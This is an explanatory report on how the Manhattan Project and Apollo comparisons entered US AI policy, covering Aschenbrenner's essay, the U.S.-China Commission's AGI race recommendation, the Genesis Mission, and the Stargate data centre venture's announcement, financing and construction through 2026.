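# Manhattan Project and moonshot rhetoric for AI in the second Trump administration

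## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and how they entered AI policy

The Manhattan Project was the secret US government programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs. The Apollo programme landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, and people now call any large project with a bold goal a "moonshot" after it. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has described artificial intelligence (AI) in terms borrowed from both programmes. That month, company leaders stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States. Energy officials later spoke of a "second Manhattan Project". In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI.

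A former AI company researcher, some allies of the Trump campaign and a congressional commission brought the Manhattan Project comparison into AI policy during 2024, before the second Trump administration took office. They did not all mean the same thing by it.

### What the two programmes were

In 1939 a few scientists, fearing that Germany might be building an atomic weapon, urged the US government to speed up its own research. Little came of this until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The following month President Franklin D. Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval for a bomb, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to make it. General Leslie Groves ran the project. Since nobody could be sure which way of producing the explosive material would work, the Army built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to produce plutonium at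 Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon. The project's scientists tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

Apollo also began as a response to a rival. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and in 1961 it became the first country to send a person into space. Congress decided to fund Apollo only after that flight. President John F. Kennedy asked for a Moon landing and a safe return by the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, met the goal with Apollo 11 in July 1969 and made five more landings by the end of 1972.

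The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared the two programmes in 2009, because some policymakers wanted a similar push on energy. It compared them on funding, threat, clarity of goal, and customer. Both had clear goals. Apollo had five official ones, including scientific exploration and "preeminence in space", but one mattered far more than the rest, and anyone with a television could check whether NASA had met it. The government paid for both programmes (about $22 billion for the bomb and $98 billion for Apollo, in 2008 dollars) and was the only customer, so neither the bomb nor the lunar lander had to find a buyer.

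Both programmes had deadlines. Kennedy publicly set a date for Apollo, while the Manhattan Project's deadline came from the war. Its planners first expected the work to run from 1942 to 1944, but the real limit was when Germany might build an atomic bomb.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo differed most in their secrecy. Congress voted on Apollo's funding in the open. According to Groves's account, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the bomb from pursuing their questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for a project they knew almost nothing about. A later government that wants the Manhattan Project's speed has to decide whether it also wants this secrecy.

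The energy programmes of the 1970s are a useful third case. President Jimmy Carter called the effort to deal with the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Over 35 years the federal government spent more on energy research than it had spent on Apollo, but observers have generally judged the results less successful. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to the programmes' goals and customers. Officials wanted a wider range of fuels, commercially viable technologies and less pollution, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The intended buyers were private, so a technology that worked could still fail in the market. The Service says the Manhattan Project and Apollo may help in thinking about how much to spend, but doubts that they are otherwise much of a guide to energy policy.

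### Why the Department of Energy claims descent from the bomb project

After the war, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. According to the Department of Energy, the commission's charter continued the wartime research and extended it to basic science, energy and medicine, and the national laboratory system developed under the commission. In 1974 Congress split the commission in two, giving safety regulation to one new agency and research to another. In 1977 it merged the research agency with about 50 other energy offices to form the Department of Energy.

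The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* calls the department the "direct descendent" of the Manhattan Engineer District and says that neither it nor its laboratories would exist in their present form without the bomb project. The department still owns the federal property at most of the main wartime sites, including Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. It also oversees 17 national laboratories, whose origins Power Magazine's *From the Manhattan Project to Fusion* traces to the Manhattan Project.

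The claim is sound as institutional history, but it covers only half of the department. The Department of Energy's own short history describes two traditions that Congress joined in 1977: nuclear weapons work dating from the Manhattan Project, and a loose collection of energy programmes from across the government. The second tradition produced the muddled goals of the 1970s. An energy secretary who invokes the Manhattan Project is therefore speaking of the department's own past, which makes the comparison come easily. But a laboratory's descent from the Manhattan Project is not evidence that a new programme there has the original's single goal, funding or command structure.

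### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the argument about a Manhattan Project for AI concerns what the project would build. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and the differences matter when someone predicts when AGI will arrive. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, uses the term for technology that can do and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Fortune (2025) describes it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many things that people do easily, if those things have little economic value.

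Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In the usual account of how AGI would lead to it, AGI can do the work of an AI researcher, so a company could run a great many copies of it, and they might improve AI much faster than people can. Writers call this an "intelligence explosion". People who expect one see AGI as a brief stage before superintelligence, while others can see it as just a very valuable product. A wartime programme makes much more sense on the first view.

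### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

The fullest case for the comparison came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on keeping superintelligent systems under control. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published online in June 2024, he judged that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He based this on the recent trend in OpenAI's models. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he expected the growth in computing power and the improvement in methods behind that progress to continue.

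Aschenbrenner makes the political argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI systems "much smarter than humans", could invent weapons, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thought it would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If so, he argued, no government would leave its development to a start-up, any more than it would have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

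He gave several reasons why companies could not manage the job alone:

- They cannot keep secrets. Chinese spies could steal a finished model, which is only a very large file of numbers, and private firms have neither the vetting nor the physical security to stop a determined state.
- They have no proper chain of command. Aschenbrenner did not want a chief executive, or the board of a nonprofit, to control what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world.
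- Competition would push them to hurry through the dangerous period, when somebody might need to delay a training run for months because the safety tests looked ambiguous.
- Only a government can assemble allies and enforce limits on the spread of the technology.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to act on AI late and then all at once, and he cited Covid and the atomic bomb as precedents. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had voted trillions of dollars. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the government formed a committee that at first did very little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. The full effort began only in December 1941, once enough scientists believed that a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner thought frightening demonstrations of AI would change the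 mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, a project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

The project he described was looser than the Manhattan Project. He did not think it needed to be a nationalisation, and he compared it to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading AI companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and the power. He rejected the original project's secrecy towards Congress, which had known nothing of the bomb, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the AI project's senior officials.

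Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim, a prediction that there would be a government project, was "not normative, but descriptive." But the same chapter also advocates for the project, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start would be better. The prediction also depends on his technical forecast. If AGI is decades away, or arrives without an intelligence explosion, the pressure he expects to make the government act will not develop. Kannegieter objected within two months that the essay's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny.

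*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of the essay's claims as of May 2026, found that most of the predictions it examined about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. Most of the political predictions had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and export controls had loosened, although Aschenbrenner had wanted the technology locked down. Some of his predictions run to 2028 and beyond, so this assessment is provisional. Still, he had expected advances in AI capabilities to lead to a government project, and by spring 2026 the capabilities were well ahead of any such project.

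### The draft order of July 2024

Six weeks after the essay appeared, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were drafting an executive order that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The draft, which the newspaper had seen, included a section headed "Make America First in AI". It also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for industry-led agencies that would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

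An unnamed source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute's spokeswoman said the document did not represent its official position. The campaign pointed to an old statement that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team. The draft shows how some people near the campaign were thinking, but it was not a promise by the candidate.

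The Post's account does not mention AGI. The draft called for more military AI and fewer rules, and the phrase "Manhattan Projects" conveyed the seriousness of the intended spending. The plural matters because the original project drew much of its force from having one product and one commander, which a series of projects lacks. The Post noted that firms with existing Pentagon contracts, such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose executives had ties to the party, stood to gain from more military spending on AI.

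The same article also mentioned energy, which later became a larger theme. Trump had said on a podcast that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him more energy was needed to power AI and compete with China. One of the podcast's hosts, the investor David Sacks, had held a fundraiser for Trump at home and became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. The Post did not connect Sacks with the draft order.

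### The commission's recommendation of November 2024

The comparison first received official backing on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, and its recommendations are not binding. All 12 members approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

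It proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority under the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

Those are ways to pay and supply private companies faster. The recommendation has no budget, date, or counterpart to General Groves. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. The Commission took the name and the goal but did not say how the project would be organised, whereas Aschenbrenner had at least sketched who would do the work and where.

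The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 definition of the goal is also a problem. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled a competent human in every field would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes superintelligence. The builders of the atomic bomb could tell when they had succeeded, but Congress could not have told from this text when its AGI programme had. In March 2026, the Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the definition in a list of key AI concepts.

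The evidence is in the report's technology chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It is long and detailed, and most of it concerns ordinary industrial and military competition. The Commission divided AI into advanced chips, computing power, models and data, and found the United States ahead in most of these:

| Area | What the Commission reported in 2024 |
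|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Computing power | A US lead, which export controls help to preserve; China aiming to raise its total by about half between 2023 and 2025 |
| Models | Chinese companies behind by at least a year according to industry insiders, and by at least two according to Alibaba's chairman; some analysts saw two Chinese models near GPT-4's level on some measures |
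| Data | Advantages on both sides: more records of behaviour in China, better quality and more diversity in the United States |

The Commission also cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, heavy state investment in chips, and Chinese military contracts for autonomous vehicles and surveillance. It recalled that China had built its own atomic bomb by 1964 through a national programme, Project 596. This evidence supports the view that China wanted to lead in AI and was spending heavily on it, but does not show that China had a programme to build AGI. In its report of nearly 800 pages, the Commission mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it.

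The Commission has a partial defence in history, because the scientists of 1939 had no proof of a German bomb either. They acted on a fear, and few people now blame them. But they could say exactly what they feared, and the Commission did not argue that suspicion alone justified starting a race for AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Martina and Tong that China was racing towards AGI and that the United States had to take this extremely seriously, but the report contains no direct support for that claim.

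Helberg is the clearest link between the recommendation and the new administration. He had given an opening statement at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), on which the technology chapter draws. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, one of the contractors that the Post had listed as likely to benefit from military AI. In December 2024 Trump chose him as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025. The post gave an advocate of the AGI race a senior diplomatic role, but no control over the laboratories or their budget. Aschenbrenner stayed outside government and was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion by the time Fortune profiled him in 2025.

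### A project to build AGI, or a measure of effort

By January 2025, "Manhattan Project" had two uses in American AI policy. Aschenbrenner and the Commission used it to mean a project to build AGI. Anyone who proposes such a project is claiming that AGI is possible, that it is close enough to be worth a crash programme, and that getting it first would matter enormously. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted American leadership in AGI but thought Apollo, which they saw as an effort of the whole society, was a better model.

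The July 2024 draft order used the name as a measure of effort, much as Carter had used war. A speaker can promise a programme as urgent or as large as the Manhattan Project without saying anything about AGI or believing in it. The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 makes this kind of comparison. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes its description of an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Such a claim can be tested by looking at money, staff and speed, but a promise to build AGI must also be tested by whether the machine can do what its builders said it would.

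## The Stargate announcement of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump announced Stargate, a new venture that was to invest $500 billion in American data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. The leaders of the three companies behind it stood with him in the Roosevelt Room of the White House: Larry Ellison, chairman of the software and cloud computing company Oracle; Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI.

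Nobody at the event mentioned the Manhattan Project or Apollo, according to the official transcript, Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). But Son and Altman both spoke of AGI with the President beside them. Two months earlier, the U.S.-China Commission had asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, and the two executives were now saying that private companies would build it anyway.

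### What each speaker said

Trump spoke first and described Stargate as a building project. He called it the largest AI infrastructure project in history "by far", and said it would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". He recalled his career in real estate and admired the size of the buildings. He mentioned China mainly as a rival for the investment, a milder sort of race than the Commission's. He wanted the technology to stay in the United States, and said that money like this would normally have gone to other countries, particularly China.

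Trump mainly offered the companies help with electricity, and he did not offer them public money. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he said he would use emergency declarations to get the data centres built. The companies could generate power at their own sites.

Trump never mentioned AGI or superintelligence at the announcement. He came closest when he said Stargate would "lead to something that could be the biggest of all", without explaining what that might be. He introduced Altman as by far the leading expert, based on everything he had read, but asked him about cancer after Altman finished speaking about AGI.

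Ellison said that the first data centres were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each, and that the number would grow to 20. As an example of their use, he cited electronic health records, which he said could let a doctor on a reservation see how a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital, would treat the same patient.

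Ellison returned to the lectern to answer Trump's question about cancer. He explained that fragments of a tumour float in the blood, so AI could find a dangerous cancer from a blood test. Doctors could then sequence the tumour's genes and design a vaccine for that one patient, and robots could make it in about 48 hours. The 48 hours covered only this last step, once everything before it worked. Ellison did not say when that would be, and he never mentioned AGI.

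In December, Son had promised Trump $100 billion of investment, and Trump had asked for $200 billion. "Now I came back with $500," Son said. Trump, however, described the December pledge as a separate sum on top of Stargate. Son said the partners had signed their agreement the day before and would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost.

He then said, "I think AGI is coming very, very soon," but added that AGI was not the goal. He said artificial superintelligence would follow and would solve problems that people had never imagined they could solve, but he did not define either term.

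Altman said he did not have much to add, but he thought Stargate would be "the most important project of this era". Son had talked about when AGI would arrive. Altman took up his phrase to talk about where, thanking the President for making it possible "for AGI to get built here", along with hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new industry. When Trump asked about medicine, Altman predicted that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate" as the technology progressed, and suggested that Son and Ellison could say more.

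Reporters mostly asked about subjects other than Stargate, such as Trump's pardons for the Capitol rioters, tariffs and Ukraine. Near the end, one asked whether he would rescind President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres and energy production. Trump asked, "On which centers?" and then said no, because it sounded like something he would like. He revoked the order in July 2025, but his replacement order also made federal land available. OpenAI's largest planned site, in Ohio, is partly on land that the Department of Energy controls.

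### A date for the money, none for AGI

Son said the partners would "immediately start deploying $100 billion", with a goal of $500 billion within four years, before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Meeting that goal would require an average of $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of American GDP.

The written announcement was more cautious than Trump's spoken promise. Trump said that Stargate "will invest" $500 billion "at least", while Son called that sum a goal. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank published the same day, said that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion. The partners were still looking at sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so whatever they had signed on 20 January had not settled everything.

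The statement also gave SoftBank financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and named Son chairman. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, would provide the first equity. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. The partners did not publish how much each would contribute. They did make clear that the data centres were for OpenAI, so the $500 billion was for one company's computing, not for the American AI industry in general.

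Near the end of the announcement, the partners said they looked forward to developing "AI—and in particular AGI—for the benefit of all of humanity", and called Stargate a critical step on the path. They didn't define AGI or give a date for it. Anyone could check in January 2029 whether the partners had spent $500 billion, but Son's prediction that AGI was coming "very, very soon" had no deadline, and whether it has come true depends partly on which definition of AGI one uses.

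Son was more precise elsewhere. In October 2024 he told a SoftBank conference in Tokyo that AGI would arrive within two to three years. Later that month he told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI 10,000 times as smart as a person would exist by 2035. In February 2025, two weeks after the White House event, he said in Tokyo that AGI would come sooner than he had recently thought. If Son exaggerated at the White House, he did so no more than he did for other audiences.

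Altman's views on AGI that winter are harder to determine. In December 2024 he told a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and would matter much less. In an interview that Bloomberg published in early January, he said somebody would probably develop it during Trump's term. The same week he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". But on 20 January, the day before the announcement, he wrote on X that the hype was out of control and that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it".

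These remarks are consistent if Altman expected AGI within about four years, the same period as the $500 billion investment, but he left that forecast out of his speech. He also seems to have had a more modest idea of AGI than Son, because he thought it would matter much less than people expect, while Son saw it as the last step before a superintelligence that would solve mankind's problems.

### What existed before the announcement

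The name Stargate had already appeared in March 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre project that would include an AI supercomputer of that name, due to start up in 2028. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, mentioned this report in its story on the White House event and said it was unclear whether the new Stargate was an update of the old one.

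According to BeBeez, a finance news site, the talks with Microsoft collapsed in 2024 because Microsoft had become wary of spending so much on a company that was turning into a rival, and OpenAI was frustrated by Microsoft's pace. Trump's election then gave OpenAI a chance to revive the idea with other partners. This account is secondhand, but it fits the January statement, in which Microsoft supplied technology but no equity.

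Work in Abilene was also under way more than five months before the election, while Biden was president. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has reconstructed the site's history from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Its timeline in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* starts at the end of May 2024, with workers clearing land for the first two buildings. Son's claim that the partners would not have decided without Trump's victory, and Ellison's that the work would be "simply impossible" without him, can at most be true of the larger plan.

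### Musk's objection

Within hours of the announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X that "they don't actually have the money". He said he had it on good authority that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers and the leader of the administration's cost-cutting effort, was publicly contradicting the President's first big announcement on AI. He was also an interested party, because he had helped to found OpenAI, was suing it, and owned a competitor, xAI.

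Altman replied the next day that Musk was wrong, "as you surely know", and invited him to visit the first site. He wrote that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told CNBC that he was good for his own $80 billion, the amount Microsoft planned to spend on data centres that year. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that Musk hated one of the people in the deal, and that the companies, not the government, were putting up the money.

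None of these replies answered Musk's objection. The Texas building site showed only that someone had paid for that site, and Microsoft's budget was separate. The partners could have responded by publishing how much each had committed, but they did not. Musk's figure had no public evidence behind it either, and projects of this size rarely start with all the cash they need, because developers normally borrow against a tenant's promise to pay rent. Whether lenders and partners would keep coming forward mattered more, and took longer to become clear.

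### How OpenAI measured progress

OpenAI soon began to report Stargate's progress in gigawatts rather than dollars. The industry describes data centres by how much power they can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Early reports on Stargate's progress were unfavourable. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and SoftBank had clashed over the terms of their partnership, including where to build. *Stargate Mysteries Multiply* (2025), a summary by the analyst firm Futuriom, notes that the partners had reportedly cut their near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year, perhaps in Ohio. As soon as the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI announced that it and Oracle would develop about four more gigawatts, which brought the capacity under development, including Abilene, to over five gigawatts.

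Both accounts were partly right. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, acknowledged that long negotiations and decisions about locations had slowed the project, Seetharaman and Wang reported that autumn. But OpenAI had found it could go ahead with Oracle while still negotiating with SoftBank, the partner with "financial responsibility".

In September 2025 the three companies announced five more sites. OpenAI (2025) put the total at nearly seven gigawatts, including projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company outside the original partnership, and said Stargate was ahead of schedule to secure "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment by end of 2025". It missed that deadline. *Stargate Community* (2026), an OpenAI post marking the first anniversary, described the company as "well beyond halfway" to ten gigawatts "in planned capacity".

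OpenAI announced on 29 April 2026 that it had passed ten gigawatts. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company added more than three gigawatts in the previous 90 days and that in January 2025 it had "committed to securing 10GW" by 2029. The transcript and the joint statement of 21 January 2025 contain no figure in gigawatts, and the promise that day was about money and its deployment.

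Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that "securing" ten gigawatts of capacity meant that OpenAI had signed contracts for it. A week before OpenAI announced the ten gigawatts, Oracle had put the capacity then operating at Abilene at 200 megawatts, a fiftieth of that figure, according to Epoch AI. Signing the contracts three years early is an achievement, because power, land and chips are all scarce, but the contracts are still only promises to build the capacity.

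Meanwhile, Stargate had become harder to define. In January 2025 it was a new company with a chairman. By September OpenAI was calling it an "overarching AI infrastructure platform", and by April 2026 Bloomberg said it had "morphed into a catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data centre plans. The anniversary post even listed a campus with Microsoft in Wisconsin. The broader definition makes a target easier to reach, because OpenAI can count any new data centre towards it rather than only those built by a company with a fixed set of investors.

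### What the partners had built by December 2026

Abilene was the only Stargate site where the promised computers were clearly running. The data centre developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The first building was running by late September 2025 and the second by about the end of the year. On 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of power for the computers. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts.

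Epoch AI guessed the date of that last step from photographs. Building 8 in March 2026 looked much as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would also need seven more months. But Epoch AI's timeline also shows Building 3 starting up in late May, eight months after the September image, which would put Building 8's start in late November. Either way, the campus was probably complete, or very nearly so, by early December.

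Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the finished Abilene campus is equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips, which many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. It estimates that the whole world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at Abilene.

The other sites were much less advanced. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, covers seven American sites with more than nine gigawatts of planned capacity. Its figures cover each site's total power, including cooling and lighting, so Abilene counts as 1.2 gigawatts rather than 0.8. The table combines the survey with later news.

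| Site | Planned gigawatts | Building began | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the rest probably running by December |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | First building due in late 2026, the whole site in late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2025 | Due in late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | First building due by October 2026, the whole site in late 2028 |
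| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Due in late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Due in late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Late 2025 | No completion date; mainly a factory for servers |

Five of the six unfinished sites are due in the last quarter of 2028, and Trump's term ends the following January. Epoch AI judged in April that there was enough time to finish by 2029, but a delay of a few months at any of these five sites would push that site past Son's deadline. A first building may also start operating later than its due date suggests. At Shackelford County, that date is when the developer hands over the building, and the tenant must still get the computers running.

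Parts of the Abilene site ran late. According to Epoch AI, a regulatory filing gave March 2026 as the deadline for finishing Building 4, which probably began operating in late May. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre construction, judged the whole programme slower and more expensive than its competitors' projects in a June 2026 analysis, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

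Cleanview also explains why Trump's remark about electricity mattered in practice. For decades data centres got their power as factories did, by asking the local utility for a connection. By 2024 the wait in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests. Stargate's developers decided to build their own power plants on site, as Trump had suggested they could. At least three of the seven sites in Epoch AI's survey rely on their own natural gas plants, which avoid the wait for a grid connection but make the sites more expensive.

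OpenAI's Abilene campus also turned out smaller than Ellison had said, with eight buildings instead of ten growing to 20. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand it from 1.2 gigawatts to about two, but reportedly dropped the plan in March 2026 (TechRadar, *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*). Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* quotes Katti but presents the decision as a retreat, and reports that OpenAI split its Stargate staff into three new groups at about the same time. OpenAI did sign up for capacity elsewhere that spring, which supports Katti's account. Microsoft, the partner in the original Stargate plan, took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt site.

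### Who is paying

Epoch AI estimates that the finished Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion. This is the firmest figure for what the partners have built, and it is a minimum for their total spending because it excludes construction at the other sites. It also allows a rough check of Son's promise to deploy $100 billion "immediately". In late September 2025, eight months after the announcement, Abilene had one working building, which had cost about $3.9 billion including its chips. Even with a generous allowance for half-built halls and chips on order, the partners had deployed far less than $100 billion.

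Very little of this spending appears in OpenAI's own accounts. In June 2026, as the company prepared to go public, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that it had no debt and $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. A week later, Chang (2026) put the company's "spending web" at $665 billion in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. These figures are compatible because OpenAI mostly rents. Other companies buy the land, put up the buildings and own the chips, and OpenAI promises to pay them for years.

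SoftBank's money has mainly gone into OpenAI itself. On 10 November 2026, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* that SoftBank's results showed a total investment of $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. SoftBank invested the latest $30 billion in three equal payments in April, July and October. OpenAI can spend this money on salaries or research as well as on rent, so it would be wrong to count it as spending on Stargate construction.

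SoftBank borrowed to fund at least part of it. It paid for the October instalment with bonds issued in September, and it has since repaid the short-term loans it took out for the earlier instalments. The same results included a loss of 1.1 trillion yen, about $7 billion, for the three months to September. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, linked the loss to worries about AI investments and noted that SoftBank's shares had fallen by about a third in a year.

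Musk was right that the partners did not have $500 billion, and probably right that they did not have even $100 billion ready to spend. He was wrong if he meant that they could not raise large sums, because SoftBank found far more than the $10 billion he had mentioned, and lenders and suppliers financed a campus that is now operating. Raising the remaining $400 billion or more depends on whether funders keep believing that OpenAI will be able to pay its rent.

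In the largest deal so far, OpenAI (2026) announced on 17 August 2026 that it would lease about eight gigawatts of capacity at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus under a 20-year lease. It expects to have the first 800 megawatts ready in 2028 and to finish in 2032, three years after Son's deadline. OpenAI starts paying only when capacity is ready for use, and it plans to pay from revenue it expects to earn and money it expects to raise.

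In the meantime, Nvidia has to carry the risk for much of the site. It will guarantee the financing of land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest, and will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to SB Energy (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss. The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia is in effect guaranteeing its own customer's obligations, which makes the project possible but also means that a bad year at one of the companies could hurt all of them.

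The government is contributing land to the Ohio campus, part of which is on ground that the Department of Energy has cleaned up. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for its help with the redevelopment. OpenAI expects the site to provide 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. If other data centres need as many permanent staff per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would employ only about 3,000 people permanently, so most of the 100,000 jobs Trump announced would have to be in construction or other businesses.

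### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI was also planning a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion…* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company was trying hard to protect the project from local opposition. Among its other sites, Lordstown had already banned future data centres, and residents in Michigan were fighting the project there.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates who wanted to restrict data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. OpenAI's executives met the next day to discuss whether to revise their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. They had announced no cuts or postponements. On 5 November the company promised to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of the future campuses it owns and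 operates, and to publish their water and electricity use. In Georgia it has agreed to let the utility cut its supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high.

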